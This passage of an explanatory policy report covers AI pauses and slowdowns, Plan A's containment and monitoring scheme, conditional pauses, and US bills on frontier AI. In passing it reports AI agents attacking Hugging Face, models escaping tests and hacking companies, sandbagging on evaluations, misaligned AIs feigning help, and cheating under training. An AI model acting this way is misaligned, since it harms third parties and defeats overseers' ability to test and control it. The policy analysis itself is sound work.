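| Equally capable states | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9: both racing and both pausing are stable | *C* above 8.9 |
| Leader has a 90% chance of winning | *C* below 1.0 | *C* from 1.0 to 3.7: the leader pauses and the other state races | *C* above 3.7 |

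When the states are equal, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. That advantage is enough to make a state race unless a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. When the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Diplomacy and ways to check compliance matter most in this range.

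A state with a large lead has less to gain from taking risks. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses, so it may refuse to pause. This complicates Anthropic's hope that a long American lead would help with safety, because the United States might then be willing to slow down when China is not.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two boundaries for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing easier, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

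The moratorium fails if leaders do not take the danger seriously enough. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but a president may not share their view. If both governments thought racing carried a 1 percent risk but still gave the same speed advantage, equal states would sustain a joint pause only if *C* reached about 38.

The paper argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, that year's Bletchley Park summit and the creation of safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend has not been steady. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it can be developed safely.

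The model also leaves out elections, disagreements within governments and the possibility that states would change course after seeing what their rivals did. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

The model's most doubtful assumption is, in effect, that slower development would give researchers enough time to solve alignment completely. In the model, one of the states still builds superintelligence after both have paused, but with no risk of losing control. If a pause reduced that risk only from 15 to 10 percent and slowed each state just as much, equal states would need a *C* of about 6, instead of 1.6, before a joint pause was stable.

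## Would a legally required slowdown help or harm alignment research?

A slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast AI capabilities advance. Developers can choose one, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, or the law can require one. Roussel and colleagues assume that a slowdown would give researchers enough time to solve alignment, but people who study AI policy disagree about whether it would help at all. Supporters expect a legal limit to move people and computing power into alignment, while opponents fear it would deprive alignment researchers of the models they most need to study.

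### Why a slowdown might help

The simplest benefit of a slowdown is more time for research. Even if technical AI safety stayed at its 2025 size of about 600 people, each year of delay would add about 600 person-years of work before more dangerous systems arrived. Companies can't always get the same result by hiring, because researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

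A limit on capabilities research also makes alignment research cheaper for a company, because its researchers have fewer profitable alternatives. Suppose one more researcher would be worth $3 million a year to a company if she improved capabilities, $2 million if she improved products, and $1 million if she worked on alignment. Without a limit, assigning her to alignment instead of capabilities costs the company $2 million a year. If the company has already reached a legal cap on capabilities research, her most profitable alternative is product work, so assigning her to alignment costs $1 million a year.

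But the company would still prefer to have her improve products, so a slowdown alone might produce better chatbots and little extra alignment research. To change the company's choice in this example, the law would have to make her alignment work worth at least $1 million more to the company, perhaps by making permission to sell depend on that work.

Companies also have less to fear from their rivals when the same limit applies to everyone. In Gan's model, requiring extra safety research reduced the risk of catastrophe far more when the companies also had to keep to a common pace.

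### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a slowdown meant to give people time to solve alignment. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to Plan A calls it a wish list rather than a prediction. The story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests.

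The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China to take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 percent would make slow progress, because a training run that takes two months on all of its chips would take about 11 years on the hidden ones.

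From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and companies continue to train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, the governments stop raising the ceiling. They plan to spend about ten years using these AIs to solve alignment, along with many other problems.

A company at the ceiling gains nothing by trying to exceed it, so it can use its researchers and chips for other work. But most of the new alignment research would come from the AIs. In the plan's scenario, they do tens of billions of years' worth of research, compared with the 600 years' worth that people did in 2025.

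Misaligned AIs might only pretend to help, so the plan relies on containment at first. The AIs work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also create misaligned models on purpose, under tight control, to see what they do. The first goal is to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research.

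By ending the race between developers, the plan would also remove their reason to rush towards designs whose reasoning people can't read. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would then continue to work.

Inspections would let each government see what the other country's companies were doing, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. Alignment methods might still stay private, since an inspector could confirm that a company had run an experiment without explaining it to competitors. However, companies would have less reason for secrecy. Aschenbrenner expected developers to hide alignment methods that gave them an advantage, but under a shared ceiling on capabilities, a better method would not let a company sell a more capable model than its competitors. A company might still hide a method that made its products more reliable.

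Plan A needs much better containment than OpenAI had when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also needs monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop, and it needs China to agree. The AI Futures Project considers China's agreement plausible because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

### Does alignment research need more capable models?

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model, some people wanted to ban developing anything stronger. Opponents replied that alignment research depends on trying methods on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. With only GPT-4 and weaker models, they argued, researchers would learn little about the faults of stronger ones.

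The opponents pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading theoretical group of the period, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Once researchers had access to large language models, they soon learned to turn them into fairly helpful and harmless assistants. This history suggests that a pause could slow alignment research, but the field was also much smaller before 2020, and researchers would keep their existing models during a pause.

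Research from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this argument. Emergent misalignment, a broad form of misbehaviour, affects stronger models more, so researchers who studied only weak models would have underestimated it. Nobody could have used the models of 2020 to study how hundreds of agents cooperate in a cyberattack.

Other results suggest that researchers can learn a lot without the newest models. Chen and colleagues' AI agents developed methods that also worked on larger models than the ones the agents used. Better models have not made alignment as easy as some opponents of a pause hoped. In Anthropic's experiments on cheating, models remained misaligned when acting as agents after standard safety training. These opponents had expected training to remove a model's secret plans, because it can adjust every part of the model.

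The objection was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now, as Amodei also argues. A slowdown today would delay the discovery of faults that appear only in the next generation of models, but researchers could still study the many unsolved faults in current ones.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause begins only when a model shows a specified sign of danger, and ends when its developer can show that the danger will not arise. For example, a law could require a pause once a model can do 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, with 80 percent reliability.

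A pause that starts only when models show a certain warning sign partly answers the objection about access to models, because researchers would have more capable models to study than if the pause had started immediately. A law like this may also be easier to pass, since companies don't have to give up anything they already do. But officials have to choose the right sign and measure it correctly. If a model hides its abilities in the test, the pause may not begin when it should.

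A mandatory pause could give companies a strong incentive to study alignment if it ends when they show that their models are safe. Suppose a pause costs a company $500 million a month. A method that shortens the pause from twelve months to eight would save the company $2 billion. If the pause instead lasts a fixed year, alignment research can't shorten it. As in the simple model of permission, a company that could shorten the pause would have reason to start this research before the pause began.

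The effect also depends on whether companies leave the pause separately or together. If each company had to produce its own evidence, the first to succeed could move ahead of its rivals, so companies would compete to do alignment research but might keep their methods secret. If one company's evidence ended the pause for everyone, each company might wait for another to pay for the research.

A poorly chosen condition for ending a pause could reward work other than alignment research. If a company only has to show that its model can't escape, it may invest in stronger containment without changing the model's goals. OpenAI's pause over its model Astra in August 2026 resembled a conditional pause, but OpenAI wrote the condition itself and decided whether Astra met it.

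Lifland argues that, given the current science of risk assessment, officials would have to make contested judgements about when to block a model. He thinks they should be able to block models anyway, but the AI Futures Project sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could use records of computer use to check whether companies comply, while they can't yet reliably check alignment. However, a fixed limit gives companies no extra reward for solving alignment. A government could raise the limit for companies that produce better evidence of safety, but it would then have to judge that evidence.

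### Hidden research and pauses that break

Opponents of a pause also worry that it would push AI research into hiding or abroad. Developers could secretly rent computers in countries without a pause, and the least cautious researchers might move there. Outside researchers would find it much harder to study the resulting models. Even legal alignment research could suffer if researchers needed government approval for experiments that might also improve capabilities.

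Plan A's inspections would make hiding harder, at least for a while. But chips and methods improve every year, and the AI Futures Project expects that people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware a university might own. Inspectors could then no longer rely on finding giant data centres. This is one reason the plan is meant to finish within a decade or two.

Chips and methods would also keep improving during a pause, and companies could use all the improvements at once when it ended. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, the same budget would buy four times as much after five years and 16 times as much after ten. A company might then jump to a far more capable model, having tested its alignment methods only on much weaker ones. The jump would be even larger if companies kept building data centres during the pause.

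This is mainly an argument against long pauses. At the same rate, a budget would buy only about 15 percent more computing power after a six-month pause. A gradually rising ceiling would also reduce the problem if the governments kept to their agreement, but they might not. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

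In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks stopping AI development and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. He sees more promise in pacing, in which people choose how fast development proceeds. But he warns that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out the details soon.

### Three bills in Congress

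By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
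| What the government could block or limit | Dangerous models | Any advanced model that lacks approval for release | Dangerous models, and how fast capabilities grow |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What a company would have to show | Results of outside evaluations, with no binding federal safety standard | Enough to win approval before release | That its models meet government safety standards |
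| Would alignment research help? | Mainly if evaluators look for misalignment | Yes, if approval depends on alignment | Yes, through the standards, liability and oversight rules |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Without a binding standard, a company could give auditors the results of tests it already runs. It would have a stronger reason to do new alignment research if it expected auditors to find faults serious enough for the government to block its model.

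The MONITOR Act comes closest to the simple permission model, because a company could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues write that the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach has focused on cyberattacks and other security risks. If the approval process had the same focus, companies would gain more from improving misuse safeguards than from doing alignment research.

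The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues, and it would give companies the most reasons to study alignment. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and might catch problems like those that led to the incidents of summer 2026. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Filtering users' requests would do little to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because no user asked for it.

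The draft would also let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Companies that use AI agents for much of their research would then have a reason to study scalable oversight, so that people could supervise work they can't easily check.

CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or how fast companies increase the resources they use to develop frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think that, together with the oversight rule, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A growth limit could give alignment researchers more time, but it would restrict careful and careless companies equally unless CAISI relaxed the limit for companies with better evidence of safety.

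Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Companies could use the time for research, but they would probably also release several more generations of models. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but such orders leave little time for research, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

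Recent accidents may have helped the bill's supporters. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies. The bill would add civil penalties, which would have to be much larger than California's $1 million maximum to matter to a frontier developer. It has one Republican sponsor, and its prospects are uncertain.

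### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal law include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding how. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models' capabilities. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

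Because the wait restricts only capabilities research, it could give alignment researchers an advantage. Suppose a company trains a significantly more capable model every four months and has to wait 60 days before using each one for capabilities research. Its alignment researchers could use its best model all the time, while its capabilities researchers could use it only about half the time. The advantage would shrink if companies could pass off capabilities research as safety work. For example, a company might claim to be making a coding agent more reliable when it was mainly making the agent more capable.

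The proposed wait would probably not delay dangerous AI for very long. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that companies would continue their research with the best model they had already deployed internally, which would be only slightly less capable. They and Lifland estimate the following delays:

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
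|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, with a 60-day wait |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and they are highly uncertain. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, so a real law might achieve less.

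Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two, but a delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. A 60-day wait would therefore not be enough without other measures or a much longer extension. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is more dismissive of the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted voluntarily, comparing it to slowing down from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

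Some critics question whether AI companies should have so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive called for slower development. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

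Amodei's November proposal is tougher in one important way, because it would let the government block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases. But it appears weaker than the SAFE AI Act on liability. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A company could meet that standard by taking the industry's normal precautions, even if its models remained poorly aligned.

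California may act before Congress does. On December 8, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would make the largest developers wait before using new models to automate frontier AI research, but let them use the models for safety and security work immediately. It would also limit the share of computing power they could use for frontier AI research. Both limits would apply from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. If safety experiments counted towards the computing limit, companies might cut them to leave more room for capabilities research.

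### Is action by one country enough?

The AI Futures Project's main objection to Amodei's proposals is that a slowdown in the United States alone can't last long enough. Lifland thinks that researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and that the US lead over China is much shorter. The project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

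Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and supports export controls on chips to hold them back. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The disagreement is partly about how long alignment will take. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China. If researchers need one extra year to solve alignment, a domestic law could give them that year without letting China overtake. If they need ten years, as in Plan A, the United States would also have to slow China down. Nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how long researchers will need.

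A domestic law could still make an international agreement easier to reach. It would give diplomats more time, and regulators could learn how to measure computing power and inspect data centres at home before they had to check a rival country's.
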